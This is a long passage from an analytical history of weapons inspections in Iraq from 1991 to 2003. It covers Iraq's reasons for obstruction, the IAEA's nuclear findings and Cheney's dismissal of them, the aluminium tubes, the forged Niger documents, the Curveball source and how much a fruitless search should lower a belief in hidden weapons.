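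Some officials also feared prosecution, and in private they brought up the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders as a fate to avoid. A full history of the programmes would have described Iraq's chemical attacks and its experiments on prisoners, and lifting sanctions would not have protected anyone from being tried for them.

The dilemma grew worse because Saddam's subordinates did not reliably obey him. Economists call this a principal-agent problem: a person who gives an order depends on others who have their own interests and know things he does not. Officials spent hours pleading with their staff to cooperate with inspectors, assuring them that the order was genuine and that the alternative was war. Some staff still hid documents in their gardens, including designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. They hoped to sell the documents or were waiting for the government to fall.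 Rihab Taha's colleagues kept quiet about anthrax to protect themselves.

Saddam and his ministers repeatedly asked subordinates to confirm that Iraq had no active weapons programmes. The lecture interprets these questions as a sign of weak control rather than of interest in reviving the programmes. The written record supports this interpretation. When scientists proposed new weapons projects after the inspectors had left, officials refused, saying the projects would violate UN resolutions.

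Much of this evidence comes from witnesses with a personal stake in the matter. An official who says that his staff ignored orders to cooperate is also excusing himself. Many of the examples also date from the months before the invasion, when Iraq's leaders were far more frightened than in 1997. Iraq also had reasons besides embarrassment to keep some of its secrets. The Iraq Survey Group reported that in 1993 Kamal told a large audience of weapons scientists that the programmes would resume and expand once the inspectors left. *Regime Strategic Intent* describes Saddam as wanting to keep the knowledge needed to rebuild his weapons after sanctions ended. Some of the papers Iraq held back would have been useful for that purpose, so full disclosure sometimes meant giving up something its leaders wanted.

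### Relief that seemed out of reach

A threat works only if the person threatened believes that giving in will prevent the punishment. Pauly calls the difficulty of achieving this the assurance dilemma: the steps a government takes to make its threat more believable often make its promise of restraint less so. His reasoning implies that a government in Iraq's position should comply only if

(chance of relief if it complies − chance of relief if it does not) × value of relief > cost of complying

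Suppose, as an invented example, that relief from sanctions is worth 100 units to a government, and that complying raises its chance of relief from 10 to 60 per cent. Complying is then worth 50 units, so the government should comply if it would lose less than that by doing so. Now suppose its opponents tighten the sanctions until relief is worth 200 units, but talk so openly of overthrowing the government that it expects a 10 per cent chance of relief whether or not it complies. It then gains nothing by complying, even though the sanctions are twice as painful.

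Saddam had such doubts from the start. In August 1991, shortly after the secret destruction, he complained in a recorded meeting that he had given up his missiles and his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and received nothing in return, "not even a piece of bread". He still hoped for relief, and in November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, which it had resisted for two years, expecting the Council to lift sanctions in return. When the Council did not, Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait in October 1994, hoping to trade their withdrawal for relief, but he had to back down. A few months later, Aziz told him that UNSCOM had more questions about missiles. Saddam protested that if the inspectors closed a file and then went looking for its key, they had never closed it.

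American policy gave Saddam grounds for this view, despite the promise in Resolution 687 to end the export ban. Russia and France wanted to ease sanctions in stages as Iraq made progress, but the United States and the United Kingdom insisted on complete disarmament first. In March 1997 the American Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, said that her government did not agree with countries that wanted to lift sanctions once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. She also called for a change of government in Baghdad. In October 1998 Congress made Saddam's removal official American policy in the Iraq Liberation Act.

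President Bill Clinton would have found it hard to offer more. Lee Feinstein, who worked on policy planning at the State Department, recalled that Congress would have attacked any large relaxation of sanctions. Duelfer wrote in The Foreign Service Journal that nobody believed Saddam would stay disarmed once sanctions ended, and that the Council was unlikely to reimpose them after its members had begun to profit from Iraqi oil. The United States did not want to promise sanctions relief because Saddam could not credibly commit to future compliance.

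Throughout the 1990s, Iraqi officials asked Duelfer what it would take to restore relations with Washington, and one told him that Iraq could be Washington's best friend in the region. They never received a direct answer. Saddam concluded that he could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and in 1998 he chose to do without the inspectors. After the invasion, a former American inspector tried to settle old questions about the material balance by asking captured Iraqi scientists. They were surprised that he cared about the answers, because they had assumed that the accounting was a pretext.

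Pauly concedes that his theory does not explain why Saddam readmitted inspectors in November 2002, when he had less reason than ever to think that cooperation would save him. The break in 1998 also has a rival explanation. At the end of 1996, the UN's Oil-for-Food programme began letting Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, this rescued the economy, and Iraq also earned about $11 billion from smuggling and other illicit trade between the early 1990s and the invasion. Saddam may have stopped cooperating partly because relief had become less valuable to him as well as less likely.

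### Fitting the explanations together

Three of the explanations describe drawbacks of complying. Full disclosure might have weakened Iraq against Iran, exposed Saddam's guards, or led to more questions and perhaps criminal charges. The assurance dilemma concerns what Iraq expected in return. Saddam might have accepted most of these drawbacks for a reliable offer of relief, but without one, even a fairly small drawback was enough to make him refuse. The cheater's dilemma also made relief less likely, because an admission meant to improve Iraq's chance of relief reduced it when it shocked the Council.

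Deterrence by doubt conflicts with the other three explanations on what Saddam wanted the inspectors to conclude. If he was bluffing, he would not have wanted UNSCOM to certify that Iraq had no weapons. According to the other explanations, he would have welcomed the certification but thought that getting it required too much of him or that its benefits were too uncertain. The recordings and correspondence mostly support the other explanations, since Saddam and his advisers spent a great deal of time discussing how to get sanctions lifted and complaining that the inspectors would never finish.

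Different motives may explain different parts of Iraq's behavior over the twelve years. Kamal's first deceptions in 1991 aimed to save equipment and knowledge for later use. Fear of reopening old accounts best explains the partial confession of 1995, and concern for Saddam's safety best explains the confrontations at guard barracks. By August 1998, Iraq's loss of hope for sanctions relief probably mattered most.

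### When compliance looked like concealment

In October 1991, after inspectors had caught Iraq moving nuclear equipment, the CIA judged that Iraq was defying the Council more to "preserve future options" than from fear of revealing what it had done in the past. The University of Oxford lecture calls this a sensible judgment that the agency never seriously revisited. The CIA's view of Iraq's motives did not change even after UN inspectors privately told Washington and London in 1992 that Iraq's weapons no longer threatened the region and that most of the remaining work was accounting.

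The agency examined its mistakes in a January 2006 review, *Misreading Intentions*, which the National Security Archive later obtained in heavily censored form. The review concluded that Iraq had changed direction after Kamal's defection. Iraqi leaders feared what he would reveal, decided they could not keep up widespread deception under sanctions, and adopted a policy of disclosure. According to a passage reproduced by Time, "clumsy but genuine" Iraqi moves towards openness went unnoticed and even seemed to confirm that Iraq could hide evidence. When Iraq handed over the documents from Kamal's chicken farm, for example, analysts mainly saw how much it had managed to hide until then.

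The review is somewhat too generous to Iraq. It describes the delivery of the documents as a sincere attempt to tell the truth while saving face, although Iraq had burned some of them first and kept lying about its missile engine parts until 1998. The review is also an intelligence agency's account of its own failure, and its subtitle attributes the "picture of deception" to Iraq's reaction to inspections. Still, the agency admitted that its analysts had spent too little time considering whether Iraq had changed. They concentrated on the search for weapons and thought less about what "a paranoid dictatorship" would want to protect, such as its security and reputation.

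Iraq's attempts to remove traces of its old weapons were especially easy to misread. When inspectors returned in late 2002, officials told their staff not to use the term "nerve gas" in any communication, so that a stray phrase would not give the United States an excuse for war. In February 2003 Colin Powell played the Security Council an intercepted conversation in which one Republican Guard officer told another to remove references to nerve agents. Powell presented it as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons. The Pentagon study described by Dupuis concluded that the Iraqis were clearing away remnants of weapons they had once fielded. An officer with nerve gas to hide could have given the same order, so the recording was consistent with both explanations.

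Iraq's written declaration of December 2002 had a similar problem. Iraqi officials left out some historical details that Iraq had given before, because the activities could have had either civilian or military uses and the officials feared they would be seen as violations. Readers who compared the new text with the old noticed the omission and took it as further evidence of concealment.

Analysts had little new information that could correct these impressions. A panel that reviewed the prewar intelligence for the CIA found in 2004 that the analysis had relied heavily on material acquired before late 1998. After UNSCOM left, the agency had far fewer ways to notice a change in Iraq's behaviour and continued to judge the country by its past record.

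### What obstruction can show

Iraq's obstruction, like its lies, was evidence of hidden weapons only if a government that had them was more likely to behave that way than one without them. Iraq had hidden nuclear equipment from inspectors in June 1991, which gave some reason to think so. But by 1997 it had several other reasons to keep inspectors out, and some of them would have been just as strong if it had no weapons.

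How much a refusal revealed depended on its circumstances. Inspectors turned away from a missile factory had more cause for suspicion than inspectors kept out of a bodyguard's office, because Iraq had fewer innocent reasons to refuse access to the factory. It also mattered whether Iraq blocked all inspections or mainly inspections of its security services, and whether inspectors who eventually got in found signs of weapons or only signs that someone had removed papers. To learn from a refusal, a government has to consider what the other side might be hiding besides weapons, and the CIA admitted that it had not done this often enough.

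Each time Iraq blocked an inspection, it also lost a chance to show that a site was clean. UNSCOM was right to refuse to certify places it could not search properly, and since the burden of proof lay on Iraq, the Security Council could reasonably keep sanctions in place on those grounds. But the governments that wanted war had no better grounds for saying that an unsearched barracks held weapons than the inspectors had for saying that it held none.

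## The nuclear finding that was clear and still rejected

The IAEA came much closer to closing its file on Iraq than UNSCOM or UNMOVIC did. It judged that no nuclear disarmament issues remained when the inspectors left in December 1998, and in March 2003, after three months of new inspections, it reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Nine days later, US Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that the agency's head was wrong. One of his reasons was that the IAEA had missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme before the Gulf War.

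### How the IAEA missed the programme

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a country without nuclear weapons, and in the 1970s it agreed to declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA. In the 1980s inspectors regularly checked the material it had declared, while Iraq built an undeclared weapons programme.

For about twenty years the IAEA had concentrated on declared material at declared facilities, a limit set by practice rather than law, according to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. It looked for secret production inside those facilities but not for nuclear material elsewhere in the country. Iraq needed only to put its secret work in other buildings, some of them at Tuwaitha, the research centre that inspectors already visited. In *Timeline Iraq*, Baute (2004) blames a general assumption that countries that had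 joined the treaty would keep their word. Jacques Baute ran the IAEA's Iraq office, so he was defending his employer, but the rules he describes do explain the failure.

American intelligence agencies knew more but also missed a great deal. According to Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, they knew that a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim was secretly producing uranium concentrate, and Western governments had tracked Iraq's centrifuge purchases for years. But the agencies did not expect Iraq to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, a slow method that nuclear powers had abandoned.

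### Records that Iraq had not written for inspectors

Iraq's first nuclear declaration in 1991 was a few paragraphs long and listed only what the IAEA already knew. But under Resolution 687, inspectors could now go to any site, question anyone and demand any document. Within weeks they found undeclared factories and tonnes of undeclared nuclear material. They also wiped surfaces with cloths and had laboratories analyse the particles, a method that can reveal what a building was used for even after its owners have removed the equipment.

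In September 1991 a team raided two office buildings that American intelligence had identified. Iraq took back the papers from the first. At the second, the inspectors refused to hand over the papers, and Iraqi forces held the team in a car park for several days. The team got two progress reports on the weapons programme out of the country, and these guided the inspections for years.

Foreign suppliers' records were just as useful. Kelley, an American who was a deputy leader of the IAEA's Iraq team, recalls that centrifuge experts arrived knowing the serial numbers of machines that European companies had delivered, so they could check Iraq's declaration against an independent list. Inspectors could seldom do this for chemical shells or tanks of anthrax. After Hussein Kamal defected in 1995, Iraq added documents on centrifuges and bomb design and let inspectors question its specialists instead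 of a single spokesman.

By early 1994 the agency had removed all the plutonium and highly enriched uranium from Iraq and destroyed the equipment for making more. It hurried because it feared the inspections might end early. Kelley regrets that inspectors destroyed centrifuge rotors, the cylinders that spin inside the machines, before anyone had studied how Iraq's designs had developed. Iraq had kept few records of this work, so the inspectors themselves caused part of the remaining gap in the evidence.

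### Why nuclear work is easier to trace

A country that wants to make its own bomb must get uranium, convert it into a suitable chemical form, and either enrich it or use it in a reactor to produce plutonium. Each step requires specialised equipment, much of which Iraq had to buy abroad. Inspectors who can show that a country cannot carry out one essential step do not have to account for everything else. A biologist, by contrast, can start a new stock of anthrax from a single vial, using equipment that also makes vaccines or animal feed.

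Inspectors can also weigh uranium and detect its radiation. In December 2002 they counted, weighed and tested the uranium that Iraq still held under IAEA seal and found no discrepancies, according to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General*. They took samples from Iraq's main waterways as well, and the laboratories detected radioactive isotopes that Iraq was allowed to use in medicine. This showed that the survey could pick up small amounts of radioactive material.

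Even so, the nuclear accounts did not balance perfectly. Some uranium from a processing plant at Al Jesira remained unaccounted for, although new information from Iraq reduced the amount. Iraq also said it had blended 32 of its 228 tonnes of HMX, a high explosive usable in nuclear weapons, into explosives that went mainly to cement works for quarrying. Inspectors followed the paperwork and found traces of HMX at the declared sites, but they could not measure how much had been blown up. A similar problem had kept files on chemical munitions open for years. It mattered less here, because neither HMX nor unenriched uranium can be made into a nuclear weapon without an enrichment plant or a reactor at some stage.

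### What remained uncertain in 1998

In a work programme dated 19 March 2003, the IAEA (2003) wrote that at the end of the earlier inspections "there were no unresolved disarmament issues in the nuclear area". Iraq had apparently never made a nuclear weapon, had produced no more than a few grams of weapons-usable material by its own processes, and had no equipment left for making a significant amount. The agency added that there were still questions about the past, and that answers from Iraq "would have reduced the uncertainty in the completeness of the IAEA's knowledge".

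The IAEA's (2003) earlier report to the Security Council, sent on 27 January, used the slightly more cautious wording "no key outstanding disarmament issues" and listed the remaining questions. Inspectors did not know exactly how far Iraq had got with bomb design and centrifuges, or how much foreign help it had received. They also lacked evidence that Iraq had abandoned its nuclear ambitions for good.

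UNSCOM might well have kept a file open over questions like these, but the IAEA could close its file because it had designed its long-term monitoring to allow for them. Inspectors could assume, for example, that Iraq had a better bomb design than it admitted, and watch for the enrichment plant it would still need. But monitoring could not show that Iraq had given up its nuclear ambitions. The agency wanted Iraq to pass laws against banned weapons work, but a government that intended to cheat could also pass such laws.

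### The search for a revived programme

Inspectors were absent from Iraq for almost four years after December 1998. Baute acknowledges that this was long enough for significant nuclear progress, given what Iraq had achieved between 1987 and 1990. When the IAEA returned in November 2002, it therefore investigated afresh whether Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. By 17 March 2003 it had carried out 237 inspections at 148 locations, 27 of them new, and had entered more than 1,600 buildings.

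Nuclear inspectors first checked construction that satellites had photographed during the inspectors' absence. Governments suspected nuclear work at eight sites, and the inspectors found none at any of them. Much of Iraq's industrial equipment had deteriorated, and fewer than a third of the old centrifuge team still worked for the company that succeeded it.

#### The aluminium tubes

Between 2000 and 2002 Iraq tried to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA believed they were meant for centrifuge rotors and saw them as compelling evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The US Energy Department, which had its own centrifuge experts, thought they were more probably for artillery rockets. But the tubes' tolerances, the limits on how far their dimensions could vary, seemed too strict for a simple rocket.

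Iraq said it was copying an imported 81-millimetre rocket. It said it had bought 160,000 tubes for the rockets in 1988 and 1989, but that most had no protective coating and had corroded in storage, so it needed new ones.

The IAEA inspected the rocket factories, took samples of the tubes, interviewed staff, and read design documents, purchase records and committee minutes. It found that the tolerances were strict because engineers had set the original figures before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets, and successive committees had revised the specifications after the copies performed badly. A team of centrifuge specialists concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way.

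The IAEA did not rule out using the aluminum tubes in centrifuges, and it noted that buying them was illegal either way because Resolution 687 banned the supply of weapons parts to Iraq. The ban also gave Iraq a reason to buy rocket parts discreetly through private traders, so the secrecy was weak evidence of a nuclear purpose. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group also concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes.

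#### The Niger documents

The second claim was that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, in West Africa. In January 2003 President Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa. The IAEA reported the same month that it could not draw a conclusion without more specific information.

The IAEA then received documents that appeared to record an agreement for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq between 1999 and 2001. Both governments denied it. Iraq suggested that the story might have started with an Iraqi official's visit to Niger in February 1999. The IAEA compared the form, contents and signatures of the documents with those of genuine letters from Niger's government and concluded, with the agreement of outside experts, that the documents were forgeries. One of them mentioned a meeting on Wednesday, 7 July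 2000, but that date was a Friday.

This finding ruled out the reported uranium sale but could not show that Iraq had never sought uranium anywhere. The IAEA said so in its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report* and promised to follow up any new evidence. The Iraq Survey Group later found no evidence that Iraq had sought foreign uranium after 1991.

Investigators also searched Iraqi trading companies for signs of other nuclear purchases and copied about 100 gigabytes of computer data. Kelley believes these records showed that the claims of a nuclear programme were false. But the agency was still analysing them when it reported in April 2003, so they could have contributed little to its findings before the war.

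### ElBaradei's report and Cheney's reply

On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the Egyptian lawyer who headed the IAEA, told the Security Council that three months of intrusive inspections had so far found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had resumed work on nuclear weapons. His statement, published as *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, said the agency would continue to investigate the tubes, some magnets and Iraq's purchasing networks. In his memoir, *The Age of Deception*, ElBaradei writes that in January he could not yet clear Iraq. By April the agency thought it would have needed another two to three months.

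On 16 March, Tim Russert put the finding to Cheney, according to a transcript of Meet the Press (2003). "I think Mr. ElBaradei frankly is wrong," Cheney replied. He said that the CIA and other American agencies disagreed with the IAEA, that Saddam Hussein had pursued nuclear weapons for decades, and that he was very good at hiding the work. Cheney also said that, on Iraq in particular, the IAEA had "consistently underestimated or missed what it was Saddam Hussein was doing".

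Cheney had been defence secretary during the Gulf War. He recalled being told beforehand that Iraq was eight to ten years away from a nuclear weapon, and learning afterwards that it had been only one or two. In the same answer he said that Iraq had "reconstituted nuclear weapons". Media Matters (2006), an American press-monitoring group, reports that he later said he had misspoken and meant a weapons capability. He did not say in that answer what he thought was wrong with the IAEA's work on the tubes or the Niger documents.

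### How much the old failure should count

The IAEA had failed to detect an earlier secret programme in Iraq, so Cheney was entitled to ask whether it would have noticed one in 2003. The answer depends on why it failed before. If inspectors had been looking in the wrong places, and inspections had since been widened to cover the whole country, the earlier failure was a poor guide to how well the new system would work.

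Inspectors in the 1980s were not looking where Iraq's secret programme was, so they would probably have reported no violation whether or not it existed. Their clean reports were almost no evidence about undeclared sites. By 2003 inspectors could enter any building without warning, and they had environmental samples, captured records and a decade's knowledge of Iraq's scientists and suppliers. The IAEA had used many of these powers to expose the old programme in the 1990s, and that record is a more relevant test of the 2003 inspections than its performance under the earlier rules.

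The objection would have been stronger if it had cited the agency's record after 1991. Iraq did not give the IAEA details of its 1990 crash programme to make a bomb from reactor fuel until August 1995, so inspectors with sweeping powers learned of an important plan four years late. But they had accounted for the uranium and removed it from the country. They were better at tracking materials than at discovering plans, and a revived programme would have needed materials.

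Inspectors had relied heavily on American intelligence in 1991, and in early 2003 they complained that governments were giving them little information they could act on. The lack of information may have made them less likely to find a hidden site. It was also a reason to doubt how much the accusing governments knew, since they had a strong incentive to direct inspectors to a working centrifuge plant if they could locate one.

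Cheney's argument from past failure also applied to the American intelligence agencies, which had told him before the Gulf War that Iraq was eight to ten years from a nuclear weapon. That estimate was far too high. If such a mistake discredited the IAEA, it should also have reduced his confidence in the agencies he cited against it. In 2002 their analysts were afraid of underestimating Iraq again, which made them more inclined to interpret ambiguous purchases as nuclear.

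Finally, an agency's reputation matters most when others have to take its word. Outsiders could not repeat 237 inspections, so they could reasonably consider the inspectors' record when judging the general finding. But anyone with the Niger documents could use a calendar to check whether the day of the week matched the date.

### Doubts that inspectors could not remove

The IAEA never offered certainty. It warned in its work programme that verification could not rule out "simulations on personal computers or laboratory work by a few scientists", and that an Iraqi purchase of ready-made weapons-usable material would be very hard to detect. More inspections could have made a large hidden programme less plausible but would have done little to rule out these possibilities. A government that considered even a small chance of an Iraqi bomb intolerable could accept every finding in the report and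 still want war.

Baute thinks the IAEA publicised its results too little. Officials who had followed the issue in the 1990s left their posts, and few of their successors read the agency's dry technical reports. This may explain some of the general ignorance of the results in 2002, but Cheney knew what the IAEA had concluded when he rejected it.

*Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?*, a study of how American intelligence treated Iraq's nuclear disarmament, puts more weight on politics. It argues that Washington's commitment to removing Saddam made his disarmament an unwelcome conclusion long before 2001. From 1998 the CIA's unclassified reports to Congress described what Iraq was still withholding but omitted that inspectors had dismantled the nuclear programme. It concedes that many relevant records are still secret, so the motive is harder to establish than the omission.

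Cheney's interview supports the view that the IAEA's evidence was not the main obstacle. Before they discussed ElBaradei, Russert asked what would happen if Saddam handed over his weapons and records and let his scientists leave the country. Cheney answered that even if the disclosure were complete, the United States would have to assume that Saddam would be "right back in business again" the next day. The only acceptable outcome he could think of was for Saddam to disarm completely and leave Iraq. Inspectors investigating whether Iraq had a nuclear programme in March 2003 could not show what Saddam would do later if he stayed in power. When Russert pointed out in a later Meet the Press interview that ElBaradei had been right about Iraq, Cheney replied, "I haven't looked at it."

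## The search of 2002 and 2003 and how to read finding nothing

Nuclear inspectors could look for uranium and enrichment equipment, which Iraq would have needed to make its own bomb. UNMOVIC, which began inspections in November 2002, had no comparable test for chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had also declared no stocks or factories for the years after 1998 that could give UNMOVIC a starting point. UNMOVIC compared its position to UNSCOM's in 1991, when Iraq denied having a biological programme that UNSCOM then took four years to expose.

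In less than four months of inspections, UNMOVIC found no active weapons programme or hidden stockpile. How much this should have reassured anyone depended on how likely the inspectors were to find weapons if Iraq had them.

### Sixteen weeks of inspections

Between 27 November 2002 and 17 March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, according to the Arms Control Association. Inspectors had never visited 88 of these sites before. At the end of February, UNMOVIC had 202 staff in Iraq, including 84 inspectors, and was completing six or seven inspections a day. Inspectors went to factories, ammunition depots, universities, farms, presidential sites and private houses, always without notice. UNMOVIC saw no convincing evidence that Iraq ever knew in advance where they were going.

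The inspectors had ground-penetrating radar, ultrasonic detectors to examine the inside of warheads, and about 35,000 tamper-proof tags and seals for equipment. By the end of February they had taken more than 200 chemical and 100 biological samples. Their laboratory in Baghdad had screened three quarters of these, and the results were consistent with Iraq's declarations. Eight helicopters supported the teams. An American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft flew its first mission for UNMOVIC on 17 February, and a French Mirage followed on 26 February.

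They had less success with witnesses. In December Iraq supplied a list of people who had worked on the old programmes, but it left out some whom Iraq had named in earlier declarations. Its list for chemical weapons was clearly incomplete too, with fewer than 132 names against more than 325 in UNMOVIC's files. A scientist left off the list might have known about a hidden store.

UNMOVIC asked for 54 private interviews and got 14. At first everyone refused to speak without an Iraqi official present. Blix (2003) reported in *Weapons Inspectors' Briefing on Iraq, UN Security Council, March 7* that ten people had agreed by early March, seven of them in a single week. He doubted that anyone could speak freely inside Iraq and planned to request interviews abroad. A frightened scientist would probably have denied that Iraq had weapons whether or not it did, so such a denial was little better evidence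 than the government's own. Iraq also named people who had helped destroy its anthrax, but the UN withdrew the inspectors before they could interview them.

The inspectors did find some banned items. In January they discovered empty 122-millimetre rocket warheads, designed for chemical weapons, at an ammunition store. Later finds, including four that Iraq reported, brought the total to 18. The inspectors also found a litre or less of a chemical used to make mustard. Iraq itself had declared a larger violation. Its Al Samoud 2 missile had flown up to 183 kilometres in tests, above the limit of 150. UNMOVIC supervised the destruction of about 70 of these missiles.

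Blix said in January that he could not tell whether the empty warheads were the first sign of a hidden arsenal or scattered leftovers from an old one. By June he was somewhat more inclined to think they were debris, according to *Verifying Arms Control Agreements*, an Arms Control Today interview with him. Iraq still had more than 80,000 chemical munitions after the Gulf War, so a few empty ones were likely to turn up in a depot whatever had happened to the rest.

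About a dozen governments gave UNMOVIC intelligence. In the same interview, Blix said that inspectors had gone to many of the sites that intelligence services named and had found something in only three cases, none of them related to weapons of mass destruction. One tip had led to a cache of documents, which might have been part of a government scheme to hide papers or one scientist's private collection. Blix did not say how many sites the inspectors had visited on such tips, and three finds in ten visits would reflect much better on the intelligence than three in a hundred.

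These visits tested the informants as well as Iraq. If inspectors find nothing at a site a government confidently named, Iraq may have moved the weapons, or the informant may have been wrong. The second possibility is a reason to trust the same informant less about places nobody has searched.

UNMOVIC also checked whether Iraq had expanded the industries that a revived programme could use. It found no significant new chemical plants and only one new fermentation plant, which made alcohol. Staff numbers in the biological industries had grown by 10 to 20 per cent. These findings did not rule out a programme, because Iraq could have misused its existing civilian equipment, but they did not support claims of a large expansion.

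### A factory that could drive away

The claim that Iraq was making biological weapons in trucks was especially hard to test. Several governments had given UNMOVIC fairly consistent reports of small factories, each usually made up of three articulated trucks. One truck reportedly carried fermenters, another tanks for mixing and preparation, and the third equipment to process and store the product. According to the reports, Iraq had several of these sets and had made biological agents in them from 1998 to 2002, perhaps later.

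The idea had some basis. Iraq admitted that it had seriously considered mobile factories in the late 1980s, though it said it had rejected them as impractical. It had also moved nuclear equipment on trucks in 1991 to hide it from inspectors. Amir al-Saadi, a senior adviser to Saddam Hussein, told Blix that the risk of collisions alone would have put him off carrying biological material on the roads. Blix saw his point but still did not dismiss the reports.

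Inspectors can search a building, seal the equipment and come back later to check the seals, but a truck can drive to a place they searched the day before. Iraq moved most of its goods by road, and many thousands of its vehicles could have carried the equipment for a mobile factory. UNMOVIC pointed out that mobile factories need not have been on the roads once inspectors returned, and that their owners could easily have dismantled them and put the parts to innocent uses.

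An invented example shows how little random checks could achieve. Suppose Iraq had one mobile factory carried on three trucks among 10,000 similar vehicles, and inspectors stopped 1,000 vehicles chosen at random. They would have a 90% chance of missing any given truck and about a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of missing all three. If the drivers heard about the checkpoints and left the trucks in a barn, the inspectors would certainly miss them.

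UNMOVIC tried a more selective approach, looking for sites where the trucks might have connected to outside services and asking Iraq what mobile systems it owned. Inspectors saw mobile food-testing laboratories, workshops and large containers of seed-processing equipment. Iraq supplied photographs of legitimate vehicles that it thought might have prompted the story, according to the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003). UNMOVIC also planned random searches of freight trains and a system of movable checkpoints, supported by helicopters and drones. Blix recalled that the police forces UNMOVIC had consulted could not offer a really good model. UNMOVIC was still planning the system when the war began.

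Reports of underground factories were easier to investigate if they gave a location. UNMOVIC heard of sites from the northern mountains to a hospital in Baghdad. Inspectors visited the sites it could locate, sometimes with ground-penetrating radar, and found no underground site of special interest. They might have missed a concealed entrance, or Iraq might have emptied a site before they arrived, but repeated surveys can make it very unlikely that there is a bunker under a particular hospital. Many of the reports gave no precise location, however, and a claim that there was a laboratory somewhere under Iraq was almost as hard to rule out as a claim about trucks.

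### Curveball

Most of the American evidence for the trucks came from one man, whom American intelligence agencies called Curveball. The Silberman-Robb Commission, which President Bush set up to examine American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, tells his story in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005).

Curveball was an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum abroad. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. He said that Iraq had several mobile factories, that one had begun making biological agents as early as 1997, and that he had been present at an accident in 1998 that killed 12 people.

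The foreign service would not let the Americans question him. The Defense Intelligence Agency's collectors did not try to verify his background because they thought judging his credibility was the analysts' job. The analysts judged whether his story was technically plausible, and it was. American contractors replicated the design he described and found that it worked, but this showed only that Iraq could have built such a factory.

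Three other people seemed to confirm his account, each with a single report. One later withdrew his statement. Another came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. American intelligence officially labelled him a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody withdrew his report, and analysts began using it again two months later. The third described factories on trucks and railway cars.

In October 2002, the National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by US intelligence agencies, stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Earlier estimates had said only that it could have them. The new estimate attributed its claims about the mobile factories to multiple sources and did not make clear how much depended on Curveball.

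By then, physical evidence contradicted his account. He had described trucks driving in and out of a site at Djerf al-Naddaf, but satellite images from 2001 showed a wall across their path. Analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive American satellites. That was possible, but if analysts can explain any contradiction as deception, no photograph could show that the source was wrong.

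Some CIA officers had doubts about Curveball. One recalled that a representative of the foreign intelligence service had told him in autumn 2002 that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator. The officer said he passed this on to others, including the deputy director, who did not remember the conversation. The Silberman-Robb Commission could not fully reconcile the officials' accounts, but it found no evidence that anyone warned Colin Powell, who used Curveball's claims in his speech to the Security Council on 5 February 2003.

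After the invasion, American forces found two trailers that the CIA identified as probable biological weapons factories, and Curveball recognised some of their components. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that they were almost certainly built to produce hydrogen. Investigators interviewed Curveball's former supervisors, friends and family. The people he had named as designers of the mobile programme had never heard of him. He had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the programme began, and travel records showed that he was abroad at the time of the supposed accident. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. The CIA withdrew his reports that May and suspected that he had made up the story to gain asylum.

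Investigators could discredit Curveball without searching every truck in Iraq, by checking where he had worked, when he had travelled and whether vehicles could pass through a particular gate. Some of this would have been hard to establish before the war, but the wall blocking the gate was already visible in 2001. His exposure removed most of the reason for thinking that Iraq had mobile factories, though it did not prove that there were none.

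### How much a failed search should change a belief

A simple formula shows how far a search that finds nothing should lower someone's belief in hidden weapons. Let p be the probability that the person gave to hidden weapons before the search, and let q be the probability that the search would find nothing even if the weapons existed. If there are no weapons, the search always finds nothing. The probability of hidden weapons after an unsuccessful search is then

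pq ÷ (pq + 1 − p)

The term pq is the probability that the weapons exist and inspectors miss them, and 1 − p is the probability that there are none. Someone who starts out 90 per cent sure that the weapons exist, and thinks the inspectors would miss them half the time, gets 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.1), or about 0.82. The table gives the result for three starting beliefs.

| Chance of missing weapons that exist (q) | Start at 50% | Start at 90% | Start at 99% |
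|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47% | 89% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 82% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 47% | 91% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% |

Even a very good search that finds nothing can leave a convinced person unsure. If inspectors would find hidden weapons nine times out of ten, and they find nothing, someone who was 90 per cent sure the weapons existed should still think the chance is almost even. To lower that person's estimate to 1 per cent, the search would have to be good enough to miss existing weapons only about once in 900 times. This helps explain how two governments could read the same inspection reports and disagree without either making a mistake in logic.

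Repeated searches can in principle reach that standard. If each of ten searches has an even chance of missing the weapons, and the searches are independent, the probability that all ten miss is about 0.001. Ten mediocre searches that found nothing would therefore reduce a 90 per cent belief that the weapons existed to below 1 per cent.

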